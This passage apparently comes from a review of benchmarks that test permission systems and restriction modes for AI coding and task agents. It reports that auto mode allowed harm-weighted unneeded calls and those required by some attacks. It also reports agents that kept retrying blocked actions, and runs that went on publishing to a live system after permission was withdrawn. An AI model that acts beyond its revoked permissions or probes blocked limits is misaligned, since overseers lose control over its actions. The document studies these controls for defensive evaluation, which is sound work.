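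The strictest level lowered every combination's success rate, by at least 7.1 percentage points (Grok 4.5) and at most 18.3 (Claude Sonnet 5). Costs rose by at least 16% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and at most 167% (Grok 4.5). Part of the loss in success came from seven tasks that were impossible under the strictest level. On the other 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

The agents rarely gave up. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while the share that timed out rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refused connections. If agents respond to a mode change the same way, a user who switches to a stricter mode without telling the agent may cause a long series of failed attempts. The study didn't test this, because each run had one policy from start to finish.

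*AJAR* measures how much a permission system would allow if the agent asked. An ordinary security test records only the actions an agent attempted, so a system can score well because the agent never tried anything dangerous. Sharma and colleagues tested five systems, including Claude Code's auto mode, with both calls that a task needed and calls it didn't. For example, if a task required raising a rent payment, the unneeded call might be a transfer to a stranger.

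Auto mode allowed 30% of the unneeded calls, weighted by harm, compared with 8% to 13% for the other four systems in their standard setups. It also allowed the calls that 74 of 581 attacks required. But it lowered the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by only 3.4 percentage points, and it refused fewer legitimate calls than any other system tested.

The 30% isn't the share of dangerous actions that auto mode misses, because many of the unneeded calls were harmless. Auto mode blocks actions that look dangerous or unauthorized, not actions that are merely unnecessary. Sharma and colleagues also had to test it differently, by writing each call into the agent's standing instructions with no earlier actions in the session. When they put the instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call, which fits its design because the user's messages establish what is authorized.

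*AJAR* doesn't change modes either, but its method would suit a test of mode changes. It offers some calls at several points in a task. One of the five systems, Progent, allowed 16 legitimate calls at one point and refused them at another. A tester could offer the same call just before and just after a switch and check whether the decision changes when it should.

| Evaluation | What varies | What it leaves out |
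|---|---|---|
| Davidovich and colleagues | How strict the restrictions are, fixed for each run | Any change during a run |
| Sharma and colleagues | The call offered and the point in the task | Mode changes, and the agent's own choices |
| Santos-Grueiro | Approvals and other conditions, which change during a task | The user's mode setting and label |
| *DEPUTYBENCH* | Permissions, between twin cases | A switch from one to the other |
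| *MasDrift* | Handoffs between agents | A user changing the mode |

*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) comes close in another way, with 164 airline and retail tasks in which the user's instructions develop during the conversation. It ran each task only once per model and method, so there is little basis for judging how much the results would vary between runs.

Santos-Grueiro's study is the closest to a mode-change benchmark. In one of its experiments, three models fixed software bugs and prepared to publish the result, then lost permission to publish to the live system without notice. When the publishing service didn't check for permission, all 12 runs still published to the live system. When it did check, 11 of the 12 published to a test system instead, as their instructions allowed. A benchmark should give credit for finding a permitted alternative, which a count of blocked actions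 would miss.

The restricted environments in *Permission Denied* could be used to test switching directly. One group of runs would have loose restrictions throughout, another would have strict ones, and a third would change from loose to strict halfway. If agents in the third group broke more limits or wasted more work after the change than agents in the strict group did over the same part of the task, the switch itself would be the likely cause. Telling the agents about the change in half of the third group's runs would show how much of that harm a notice prevents.
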